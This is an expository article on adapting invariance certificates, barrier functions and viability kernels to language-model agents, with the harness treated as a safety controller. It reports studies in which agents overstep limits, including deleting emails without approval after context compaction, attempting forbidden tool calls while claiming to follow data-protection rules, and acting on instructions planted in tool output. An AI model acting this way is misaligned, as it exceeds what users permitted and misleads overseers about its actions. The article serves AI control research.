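# State Spaces, Safe Sets and Barrier Functions for Language-Model Agents in the Open World

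## What an invariance certificate says and what it needs

An invariance certificate is a mathematical proof that a system that starts in a safe condition stays in one, either always or except with a small probability that the proof bounds. Control engineers write such proofs for machines such as robots and life-support systems, and computer scientists write them for programs. In both fields, someone first writes down the variables that describe the system and the law by which they change, and the proof is about that description.

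Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of the same kind for language-model agents. An agent here means a language model together with its memory, its tools and the software that runs it. It sends messages, edits files, spends money and deals with people, and its designer starts without a law of motion for it. Researchers still don't know what could serve as the variables, the law and the safe condition for such an agent. The mathematical tools are simple enough to learn on small examples.

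### States, transitions and invariant sets

The state of a system is the information that, together with the next action and disturbance, determines what can happen next. *State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the classical definition, in which the state at one moment is the information needed, along with later inputs, to predict every later output without knowing what happened earlier. A course handout from IIT Kanpur uses a weight on a spring to show how a description of the state can be incomplete. Predicting where the weight goes next requires both its position and its velocity, because at a given position it may be moving up or down.

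A transition rule specifies which state or states can follow each state. The failure set contains the states that count as harm. An invariant set is a set of states that no permitted transition leaves.

If an invariant set contains the starting state and no failure state, the system never fails. The proof is by induction. The system is in the set at step 0, and if it is in the set at step n, it is also in the set at step n + 1, because no transition leaves the set. The prover examines only single transitions, but the conclusion holds for any number of steps, whereas a simulation of a thousand steps doesn't guarantee that the system is safe at step 1,001.

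The set has to be chosen carefully, because a set that leaves out the failure state may not be invariant. Take a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, with 7 as the failure state. The counter never reaches 7, but the set "every number except 7" is not invariant, because it contains 5, and 5 leads to 7. The set of even numbers is invariant, contains the start and leaves out 7, so it proves that the counter never fails. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, point out that a property true of every reachable state often fails the one-step test, and one has to strengthen it until it passes.

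### Barrier functions

For a counter one can describe the invariant set in a word. With ten continuous variables that is rarely possible, and a barrier function takes the place of the description. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x, and the behaviour of that number from step to step proves that the system stays out of the failure set. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, list three conditions:

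- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start;
- B(x) > 0 for every failure state;
- B(next state) ≤ B(x) for every state x.

If B starts at or below zero and never increases during a run, the run cannot reach a failure state, because B is above zero at every failure state. For the counter, setting B to 0 on even numbers and 1 on odd numbers satisfies all three conditions.

*Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) developed the method for continuous time, where the third condition concerns the rate of change of B along the motion and must hold for every admissible disturbance. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant set, so this is the same induction in another notation. The method is attractive in practice because it doesn't require computing which states the system can reach. Prajna reports applying it successfully to a NASA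 life-support system with six operating modes and ten continuous variables.

These conditions rule failure out altogether, which is too much to ask of a system subject to chance. If a long enough run of bad luck leads to failure, no function can satisfy them. The probabilistic version, which Prajna and Jadbabaie (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, set beside the deterministic one, bounds the probability instead:

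- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every failure state;
- from any state that has not failed, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x).

Probability theorists call a quantity with the last property a supermartingale. If all three conditions hold, the probability that a run from x₀ ever reaches the failure set is at most B(x₀). If we freeze each run at the moment it fails, B is at least 1 for failed runs and at least 0 for the others, so the average of B is at least the share of runs that have failed. That average starts at B(x₀) and never rises, so the share of failed runs never exceeds B(x₀), again with no time limit.

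### A queue, worked through

As an example, the length x of a queue grows by one with probability 0.3 at each step and shrinks by one with probability 0.7. The run ends when the queue is empty, and it fails if the length reaches 10. If the queue starts at length 3, no deterministic certificate can exist, because seven arrivals in a row are possible and would bring the length to 10.

The function B(x) = (7/3)^(x−10) gives a probabilistic certificate. It is positive everywhere and equals 1 at length 10. One more customer (probability 0.3) multiplies B by 7/3, and one fewer (probability 0.7) multiplies it by 3/7, so its expected next value is its present value times 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1. The run ends when the queue is empty, and B then stays constant, so B never rises in expectation. The queue starts at length 3, where B = (3/7)^7, or about 0.0027, so the risk of ever reaching length 10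 is at most 0.27%. Solving the queue exactly gives 0.245%.

Now suppose that an empty queue no longer ends the run, but stays empty with probability 0.7 and receives a customer with probability 0.3. The calculation is unchanged at lengths 1 to 9, but at x = 0 the expected next value of B is 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1.4 times the present one, so the third condition fails. The queue is now certain to reach length 10, because it runs forever and from any shorter length there is a chance of at least 0.3^10 that enough customers arrive in a row. From a start at 3, this takes about 20,900 steps on average.

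A weaker guarantee still holds over a limited number of steps. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows the expected value of B to rise by up to a constant c per step, and proves that the risk over T steps is then at most B's starting value plus c × T. For the refilling queue, c is 0.4 × B(0), or about 0.00008, which bounds the risk at 1.1% over 100 steps and 8.6% over 1,000. The bound passes 100% just before 12,000 steps and is useless from then on.

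The first queue's bound was close to the truth because (7/3)^x fits its odds exactly. A function found by search may fit much worse. Oumer and colleagues give a one-variable system in which each step halves x and adds a little noise, with starting values from 2 to 2.3 and failure between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step takes x to about 1.0 to 1.15, below the failure range, and landing in that range would take noise of at least nine standard deviations. The system is safe in practice, yet the best cubic polynomial certifies a safety probability of only 0.6%, a polynomial of degree six certifies 10.8%, and one of degree ten certifies 38.9%. A poor bound, or a search that finds no barrier, is therefore weak evidence of danger.

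### Actions, disturbances and the viability kernel

The queue runs by itself, but an agent's designer can usually intervene, so each step has two inputs: an action, which the controller picks, and a disturbance, which is anything else that affects the next state. Invariance now requires that, for every state in the set, some action keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance.

The order of those phrases matters. For every penalty shot, there is a dive that would save it, but no single dive saves every shot. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues, 2021) compares the two orders. A controller that can measure the disturbance before acting needs only a suitable action for each disturbance, while one that must act first needs a single action that works for all of them. The second condition is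 harder to meet, and any set that meets it also meets the first. A language-model agent sends an email before anyone has replied, so it must meet the harder condition.

The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. It is generally smaller than the set of states that have not failed. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives this as the reason a controller cannot rely on refusing only actions that would cause failure at the next step, because it may already be in a state from which every path fails later. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a hovering spaceship that has five possible states, the fifth being a crash. States 1, 2 and 3 make up the kernel. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but no use of the thrusters will save it. In state 3, only one action keeps the ship in the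 kernel.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains the states that meet the requirement now, from a safe set, which contains states from which the system will keep meeting it. From here on, "safe set" has this meaning, though some control papers use the term for the constraint set.

The standard way to compute the kernel is by elimination, as Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) describe in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. The procedure starts with the set of all states that have not failed. It removes each state from which no action guarantees that the next state is in the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. From any removed state, a bad enough sequence of disturbances forces failure within finitely many steps.

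For example, if the refilling queue has a door that a clerk can order shut, and the order takes effect one step late, then the state must include both the queue's length and whether the door is open, because what can happen next depends on both. The first pass removes "length 9, door open", since one more customer may walk in before the door closes. The second pass removes nothing, because at length 8 the clerk can still order the door shut in time, and at length 9 with the door already shut, the clerk can leave it shut. The remaining states form the kernel, and from any of them the clerk can keep the queue below 10 forever, even if a customer tries to enter at every step. The procedure soon becomes impractical for larger systems, because the computation grows steeply with the number of variables and may never finish.

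A known safe set can also be used to check actions while the system runs. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), a safety filter computes, for each action a robot's main controller proposes, the worst next state that an admissible disturbance could produce. If that state is in the safe set, the filter allows the action. If not, it substitutes an action from a backup controller. The main controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee depends on the filter and the model of the robot's motion.

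### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part scheme of this kind for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability of a violation. In control-theoretic terms, the world model supplies the states and the transition rule, the specification defines the failure set, and a barrier function is one form the proof can take. The paper rates verifiers from 0 to 10, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. The most demanding requirement is on the world model, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and overestimate where it cannot be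 exact. The paper accepts that the model may be wrong and calls for the result to account for that error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%.

### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model by itself turns text into text. A loop of ordinary software makes it an agent, and *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes this loop as the common core of the current frameworks. The software sends the model the conversation so far. If the reply contains a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Otherwise, the run ends.

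The software around the model is called the harness. According to *Agent harnesses*, by the software company Modular, it keeps the state of the conversation, offers the model its tools, carries out approved actions and decides whether to call the model again. An action that the model has requested but the harness has not yet carried out is a proposal. A request such as "Send this file to that address" is only text until the harness executes it, and the harness can block it before then.

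*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a policy report from the United Nations University, treats the harness as a runtime layer in its own right. It argues that testing the model alone is not enough, because people deploy a combination of model, tools, memory, permissions, control loop and recovery procedures. A certificate for an agent likewise has to cover the whole combination, since the same model can do different things with different permissions.

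A model and its harness divide the work much as a robot's main controller and safety filter do. This suggests treating the harness as the controller in a proof and counting the model's proposals among the disturbances, so that the proof need not predict what the model will write. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys physical systems with a similar design. The language model adjusts goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, a conventional controller backed by a proof runs the machinery, and the analysis treats the model's errors as disturbances of limited size. The survey presents this as a design template and identifies the shortage of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template also relies on being able to measure how far a setting is from the correct one. The error in sending an email to the wrong person has no obvious size,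 so it is better for a proof about a tool-using agent to cover any proposal the harness might receive.

### Four ingredients

A certificate needs a state, a safe set, a function and a transition rule. Automated methods are already good at finding the function once someone supplies the other three. Taheri and colleagues ran language models on 100 systems with up to eight variables. A second program tested each candidate function at 5,000 sample points and formally checked those that passed. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, solved 41 systems from a single prompt and 90 when it could look up similar solved cases and revise after failed checks. Each problem came with its variables, failure set and equations of motion written out.

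For an agent, somebody has to write these down first, and it is disputed whether an open world has a transition rule that anyone could write. The two queues show how much the rule can matter. Their rules differ in only one line, which applies at a length where nothing seems to be going wrong, but that difference changes the risk of failure from at most 0.27% to certainty.

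## What could serve as the state of a language-model agent

The queue with a door needed two state variables. A language-model agent has many more details that can affect what happens next, and a proof must account for all of them to apply to the agent.

### The sufficiency test

A candidate qualifies as a state only if, given its present value, earlier history adds nothing about what can happen next. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, split this test into two conditions on a summary of past observations and actions. The summary must determine, as precisely as the full record would, the worst cost that each action could incur now and the values that the summary itself could take at the next step. In a safety proof the cost is failure, so a state must determine whether the system has failed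 and which states can follow. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) gives the version for systems subject to chance, in which the probabilities of the next state and the expected cost may depend on history only through the summary.

The full record can always serve as the state, but it grows at every step and soon becomes impractical to compute with. Shorter summaries often fail because of a delay. Dave and colleagues show that if a controller learns the system's position n steps late, the state must contain the last known position and every action taken since. If the next position depends on several earlier ones, as in an example from *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023), the state must contain all of those earlier positions.

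To show that a candidate fails, it is enough to find two histories that give it the same value but allow different futures.

### Five candidates

The most inclusive candidate is the whole world. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) models an agent as having a separate memory and acting through a tool interface on an environment whose state is hidden. The environment, interface and memory together pass the test by construction. But this state would include the inside of a bank's servers and the intentions of everyone the agent writes to, so nobody can write it down or measure it.

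At the other extreme, the state could be just the context, the text that the model receives at a given call. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, defines the state this way and counts the tools and the harness as part of the environment. This is a natural choice for training, since the model chooses its next output from the context. It fails for a safety proof because the same delete command can be harmful or harmless in identical contexts, depending on whether the agent's working folder contains a customer database or is empty.

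A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text, do not capture everything in the agent's environment. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) writes them as a function of the current observation and the interaction history, so they cannot reflect a file that has left no trace in either. They may still suit narrower claims about what the model will write.

The harness's own records are a third candidate. They can include the permissions it has granted, the money it has paid out and the actions still awaiting approval. The harness writes these records, so it can read them exactly, and its code determines how they change. They pass the test for a claim about the records, such as "recorded spending never exceeds $100". For a claim about the world, such as "no customer pays twice", they pass only if every relevant change goes through the harness.

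The remaining two candidates are abstractions, which map detailed states to a smaller set. One is a list of true-or-false facts, such as "a backup exists" and "the user has approved the plan". Ten facts give at most 1,024 states, few enough to estimate how often each state leads to each of the others. The other is a count of milestones passed, which has fewer possible values and loses more information. If the milestones are "backup made" and "old database deleted", a count of one could mean that the agent has made the backup or that it has deleted the only copy. Fixing the order of the milestones removes that ambiguity, but the count still doesn't record how the agent passed each one.

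| Candidate | What the harness can observe | What it leaves out | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | A small part, through tool results | Nothing | Anyone |
| Context or activations | All of the context; activations only with access to the model's internals | Files, notes and events that have not reached the context | The user, the model, the harness, and anyone whose text a tool returns |
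| The harness's records | All of them | Anything that happens without passing through the harness | The harness alone, provided the agent cannot write to its storage |
| True-or-false facts | Those for which it has a reliable check | Amounts, the order of events, and facts not on the list | Anyone who can change the facts or deceive the check |
| Milestones passed | Those for which it has a reliable check | How the agent passed them, and side effects | Whoever controls the checks, including the model if it reports its own progress |

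A designer can always narrow the gap by treating everything unlisted as a disturbance and assuming the worst about it. The context then has a well-defined set of possible successors, because the designer assumes that a tool might return any text. But the context still isn't a state for the claim "the database still exists", because it doesn't determine whether the database exists now.

### Notes, files, pending jobs and other agents

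The same test applies to software that resumes interrupted agents from a saved checkpoint. If the checkpoint is a state, the resumed agent has exactly the same possible futures as the original. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve such systems. They model an agent as components that change independently, such as the main agent, its subagents, the conversation, the running tools and the files, surrounded by an outside world that no checkpoint restores.

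Existing tools save different parts of an agent's state. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves messages, intermediate results and pending steps but not the files the agent has edited. The coding agent Cline saves the project's files and links each copy to a point in the task history. E2B, which rents out isolated machines called sandboxes, saves the whole file system and the memory of running programs. None of them saves the state of a mailbox or a payment service.

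Saved notes belong to the state even when the model isn't reading them. A note such as "the client has agreed to wire transfers" may go unread for fifty steps and then change what the agent proposes. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes the whole store of notes from the part that the agent retrieves at one step. *AtomMem* (2026) treats the store as a second part of the state, alongside the environment, and models the agent as modifying the store through its actions while observing only part of it.

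The state may need to include files, since an agent may write a script now and run it tomorrow. But files alone are not enough. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the state of a sandbox consists of its files and the memory of its running processes, and undoing only the file edits leaves the two inconsistent. For example, a program that loaded the edited settings keeps using them after someone restores the original settings file.

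An agent's pending jobs are part of its state, like the clerk's order to shut the door. Two agents may each have $100 in an account, but if one has already scheduled a $90 payment, it can safely spend much less than the other. *Agent libOS* (2026) includes the model's pending actions in its checkpoint, along with messages and permission data, but excludes the state of outside providers. Under the rule for delayed observations, a harness that receives the outcome of payments three steps late must store every payment it ordered in those three steps.

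Other agents can change the same repository or shared store of notes, as *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes, and so affect one another without exchanging messages. A proof can either include the other agents' states or treat those agents as a disturbance. If it treats them as a disturbance, it needs a limit on what they can do, and their permissions are the obvious source of that limit.

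A designer can also restrict the agent until a small state is enough. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a controller that deletes idle sandboxes to free memory and rebuilds them later from saved files and its own records. It does this only between actions, and only if four things hold:

- The controller keeps the conversation and the progress of the task outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a fresh process and needs no background program, open connection or live session from an earlier one.
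- Everything that must last is in designated folders.
- The last action and all the processes it started have ended, and the controller has recorded their outcomes.

If an agent starts a background server that it will need later, the controller leaves the sandbox running. Under these conditions, files and records are enough to describe the state inside the sandbox, but they don't cover effects outside it, such as an email the agent has already sent.

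### What merging histories can cost

A designer who has a good description of the physical situation may want to leave out the model's memory. The safe way to do this seems to be to assume that, in each situation, the model might make any proposal it could make with any memory. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove that a proof about this simplified description also holds for the real agent, since the description omits no proposal the agent could make. They also prove that the simplification can shrink the region in which any proof is possible, even to nothing.

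They treat each step as a fixed sequence of events. The language model makes a proposal, and the harness observes it along with whatever else it can measure. The harness then chooses an intervention, such as executing the proposal, rewriting it, delaying it or refusing it. Next, a disturbance occurs, the system enters its next state, and the harness may receive a signal that verifies the result. A set of states is therefore safe if, for every proposal the model might make, some intervention keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance.

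Let x be the physical state and m the memory, meaning the part of the history that affects later steps. Let P(x, m) be the set of proposals that the language model might make given x and m. The merged model drops m and allows every proposal in the union of the sets P(x, m) over all memories. It allows only interventions that the harness could carry out under every memory compatible with the proposal, and it treats as possible every next state that could follow under any of those memories. Zhong and Zhu's first theorem is that if x is in the viability kernel of the merged model, then (x, m) is in the viability kernel of the full model for every memory m possible at x. This holds because an intervention that works against all the memories at once also works against each one separately. The converse can fail, as their smallest example shows.

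The example has two safe physical states, two memories and two proposals. Suppose an agent has a left and a right folder. One holds the only copy of a client's records, and the other holds only temporary files. A permanent note names the folder to empty whenever the model tidies up, and the model always proposes emptying that folder. The harness's only possible intervention is to carry out the proposal.

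| Folder with the records | Note | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Empty the left" | Empty the left | Records safe, and the situation repeats |
| Right | "Empty the right" | Empty the right | Records lost |
| Left | "Empty the left" | Empty the left | Records lost |
| Left | "Empty the right" | Empty the right | Records safe, and the situation repeats |

When the state includes the note, the kernel contains two of the four combinations, those in which the note names the temporary folder. An agent that starts in either one is safe forever. Without the note, there are only two states, "records on the right" and "records on the left", and the merged model allows both proposals in each. In each state, one proposal destroys the records, so the elimination procedure removes both states in its first pass and the kernel is empty. Each proposal has the same physical effects in both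 models, and the merged model has lost only the connection between the note and the proposal.

Zhong and Zhu also give an exact test for when merging is harmless. It covers every physical state that occurs somewhere in the full model's kernel and every proposal possible there. Each memory under which the model could make the proposal has a list of the interventions that the harness could carry out and that keep the next physical state among those states whatever the disturbance. Merging loses nothing exactly when, for every such state and proposal, at least one intervention is on every list. Pairwise overlap isn't enough, since the lists {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} overlap pairwise but have no intervention common to all three.

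This test shows that the result matters less for some agents than the folder example suggests. If the harness can always refuse and refusing is always safe, refusal is on every list and merging does not reduce safety. A real harness would refuse to empty a folder if it could not verify that doing so was safe. Refusing is not safe when something is already under way, such as a half-finished data migration or a trade the agent must close before a deadline. In those cases, the designer needs to know which histories lead to which proposals.

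### What a proposal reveals

A harness can sometimes guarantee safety only if it observes the model's proposal before acting. For example, a job may have to go to server A in one situation and to server B in another, and the harness may be unable to observe which situation it is in. If both a wrong choice and a delay count as failure, no intervention is safe in both situations. But if the model asks for an invoice only in the first situation and for a refund only in the second, the request identifies the right server. Zhong and Zhu's second theorem states that a harness that observes the proposal before acting can guarantee safety exactly when, for each proposal it might receive, some intervention is safe in every situation still possible. Observing the proposal never makes this condition harder to meet, because it can only rule situations out.

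Both theorems take the sets of possible proposals as given, which is a strong assumption for a language model. A cautious proof assumes that the model can propose anything at any time. The set of proposals then doesn't depend on the model's memory, so merging memories does no harm in that respect, but a proposal also gives no information about the situation. In the folder example, the kernel of the full model would also be empty, since the model might ignore its note. Certifying the two good combinations requires showing that a model with a given note never proposes to empty the other folder. That is a claim about a neural network's behaviour, and the harness was put in charge to avoid relying on such claims.

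Zhong and Zhu's experiment indicates how often a model departs from a list of expected proposals even in a simple setting. They gave models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families 30 tasks, each requiring two, four or six updates. Two servers were available, but only one was correct at any moment. The harness could send an update to either server or hold it. Using the wrong server or making the same update twice counted as a violation. On the first attempt at each update, the server sent the same acknowledgement whether or not it had made the change.

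The experimenters compared four versions of the harness, which they call contracts. The full contract observed which server was correct, could use server B, and read the result back. Each of the other three lacked a different one of these features. Three model families, 30 tasks and five repetitions gave 450 sets of model proposals. The experimenters recorded each set once and replayed it under all four contracts, which produced 1,800 contract-episodes.

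In 428 of the 450 episodes under each contract, every proposal stayed within the assumed list, and none of these episodes contained a violation. The full harness completed and verified all 428, with at most two attempts per update, as the theory predicted. Without information about the correct server, holding was the only intervention safe in both cases, so the harness completed none. Without access to server B, it completed 410. Without the read-back, it also completed 410, but could not certify that it had completed any of them.

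In the other 22 episodes the language model made a proposal outside the list, for example by repeating a finished update or declaring the task finished too early. The experiment then ended those episodes, and the certificate does not cover them. Zhong and Zhu bound the risk over a whole run by adding up the probability at each step that some assumption fails, but they warn against estimating those probabilities from the frequencies in one experiment. They also note that the experiment does not directly test the theorem about merged histories. It shows that the safe interventions disappear where the common-intervention test predicts, in an environment built to match the theoretical model.

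### Belief states

A harness usually cannot observe the full state, so it has to work from its record of what it has observed so far. A belief state describes which states the system might be in, given that record. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) covers the version for systems subject to chance, which assigns a probability to every possible state. For worst-case proofs, the belief state is the set of states that fit the record. Dave and colleagues show that this set passes the sufficiency test, so a belief about the state can itself serve as a state.

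To update the set, the harness first collects every state that could follow from any member, given the harness's intervention and any permitted disturbance. It then removes the states that do not fit the next observation or proposal. In the folder example, a harness with no prior information starts with all four combinations of where the records are and which folder the note names. When the model proposes to empty the left folder, the harness removes the two combinations in which the note names the right folder. The records may still be in either folder, so the harness can treat an intervention as safe only if it is safe in both remaining cases.

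This method is exact but requires a lot of computation. A system with N states, each a physical state paired with a memory, has up to 2^N − 1 belief states, because any non-empty set of states might be the set that fits the record. That is 15 belief states for 4 states, about a million for 20, and about 10^30 for 100. Zhong and Zhu construct systems that reach every one of these sets, so no better general bound exists. A running harness needs to store only one belief at a time. The heavy computation is in working out beforehand which beliefs are safe, which also requires a complete list of the underlying states.

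### Summaries written by a model

Agent software already compresses history with much less computation. When the context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The agent then works from the summary "as if it were the trajectory itself" (*Slipstream*, 2026), so the software is using the summary as a state. Zhong and Zhu's condition for this to be valid is that the summary preserves every distinction that affects which proposals the model might make later, which interventions will be available, what the harness will observe and which transitions are safe.

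Current summaries do not meet this condition. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message told it to carry on, without approving any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so even a complete summary would not have made the model reliable. In a wider test of several summarising methods, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

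In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in real coding sessions, where 81% of users' constraints remained after a compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what not to touch. An agent can recover a lost requirement by rereading its files, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the model was prompted to include constraints. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule did not return.

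In Dave and colleagues' theory of approximate states, the loss of performance is bounded if a summary of the history predicts costs and its own next value within small errors. The theory relies on a measure of distance under which similar histories have similar costs. Ordinary measures of text similarity don't have this property, since two conversations that differ only in the words "don't delete anything" are nearly identical as text but call for opposite actions.

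Wang and colleagues raised the share of instructions retained to over 90% by extracting them into a separate list and attaching it to each summary. The model still has to follow the list. A harness can also keep its own record of the approval and check it before carrying out any deletion. Then, even if the summary omits the instruction, the agent can't delete an email without approval, as long as it has no other way to delete one.

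## What could serve as the safe set

Defining a safe set first requires deciding which states count as harm. For a tool-using agent, we can look for harm in the text the model writes, the effects the harness sends out, and what happens to people as a result.

### Text, effects and outcomes

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. A rule about text might be that no message contains a full card number. A rule about effects might be that no refund exceeds the price of the order. A rule about outcomes might be that no customer misses a rent payment because of the agent's mistakes.

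The rule about text is the easiest to check, because the harness has the whole message before anyone reads it. But a model can write harmless text while doing something harmful. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance, and asked them for data they were not allowed to fetch. One model replied that it had to "follow data protection protocols" and requested the forbidden patient records in the same run. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorisation before using any tool, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 cases, all of which would have passed a check on the final message.

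A rule about effects catches such calls whatever the text says. The harness has the exact recipient and amount of a payment, but those details don't show whether the payment is a salary or a theft. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) isolates this problem with 123 pairs of cases that share the same tool call and the same instruction. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. The call alone doesn't show which case is authorised. Language models were therefore given the source as well and scored the risk of each case. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored the other 108 pairs as ties.

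People care about outcomes, but outcomes are the hardest to check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly harm a human. Making this rule precise requires a formal definition of harm, a formal definition of causation, and a world model that predicts which actions lead to harm. They point to theoretical proposals for both definitions, and note that designers can sometimes define harm for a specific setting. For the missed rent payment, the world model would have to include the customer's savings, the bank's processing times and what the customer would have done without the mistake. The harness observes none of these, and the harm may come weeks after the refund. Outcomes for a whole society are even harder to check.

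A designer usually picks a rule about effects to stand in for the outcome, such as a limit on how much the agent may charge one customer. A proof can then show that the agent keeps to the limit, but the claim that the limit protects customers from ruin needs a separate argument.

### A migration that nobody can safely stop

Some states outside the designer's chosen failure set are still unsafe because they lead to failure. For example, an agent that has just scheduled a payment it can't cover may not have caused any harm yet. The hovering spaceship was in the same position in its fourth state, when it was still in the air but certain to crash.

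Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records from an old database to a new one. The shop closes the old database to new orders during the move, and incoming orders wait in a queue that can hold an hour's worth at the busiest rate. When the queue is full, it drops orders. The agent moves the records in four batches, each taking 15 minutes, and deletes each batch from the old database after copying it. Any copy may be faulty, and the agent can't check a copy before deleting the original.

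After two batches, nobody has lost anything. If the agent stops now, neither database is complete, the shop can't reopen, and in 30 minutes the queue starts to drop orders. If it continues, it may delete records it has copied badly. Moving the first two batches back carries the same risk. No choice guarantees that the data survives, so this state is outside the viability kernel even though it isn't in the failure set.

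A verified backup changes this. Suppose the harness can restore the old database from the backup in 20 minutes, without asking anyone, and then reopen the shop and process the queue. Let q be the minutes of room left in the queue and r the minutes a restore would still take. A state during the migration is recoverable if q ≥ r. The harness may allow another batch only if q is at least 35, so that 20 minutes remain when the batch ends. It allows the first batch at q = 60 and the second at q = 45, but refuses the third at q = 30. It may then wait up to 10 minutes, for example to ask a person for advice, before it must start the restore. During the restore, q and r fall at the same rate, so q ≥ r continues to hold until the shop reopens.

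The recoverable states therefore form an invariant set under this rule, which differs from "when in doubt, do nothing" in two ways. First, waiting is safe at q = 30 but unsafe at q = 20. Second, the harness must require the backup before the migration starts, because after that it can no longer refuse without causing harm. The hour at the busiest rate and the 20-minute restore are assumptions about the disturbance. If a restore can take 40 minutes, the harness should not allow even the second batch.

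An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so qualified operators shut it down in a prescribed order (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify what that state is. A halted agent leaves behind the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent, and a clean stop must deal with each of them.

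Even stopping the agent's software can leave something behind. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for this software, killing all of a tool's processes stops them cleanly but loses partial work. If the kill comes just after a run has taken a lock and before it can respond to signals, the command keeps running and the lock stays in place. In the migration, a leftover lock could prevent the restore from starting.

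Software that resumes after a crash must also choose between waiting and continuing. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that lets a new worker continue only if the previous worker stored a valid final result. In tests with a MySQL database, the new worker never continued when the crash came before the database made the change permanent, and always continued when it came after the result was stored. When the crash came between these two points, the change was already permanent, but the new worker did not continue in any of the five runs. This default avoids building on an unconfirmed result and is right when waiting is safe. If a queue were filling up, someone would have to find out whether the change had been made before time ran out.

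### What makes a state recoverable

A backup is only one of the things a recovery needs. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is to restore it already has the authority to do so, without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

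The last requirement excludes much of what agents do. If the agent emailed customers during the migration, a restore would bring back the records but would not recall the emails. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes saving a snapshot before every destructive action, accepts this limit and recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. A local undo also does not reverse changes to a remote database. In an example from *Planarian* (2026), it removes an agent's report of its changes, but the changes remain in the database.

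Restoring the earlier state can also destroy work that someone else has done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after a second writer had edited it too. Putting back the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A rule that restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since never lost any work, but it also never undid the agent's edit in these tests. In the migration, the queue prevents this loss because the new orders wait outside both databases while the harness restores the old one.

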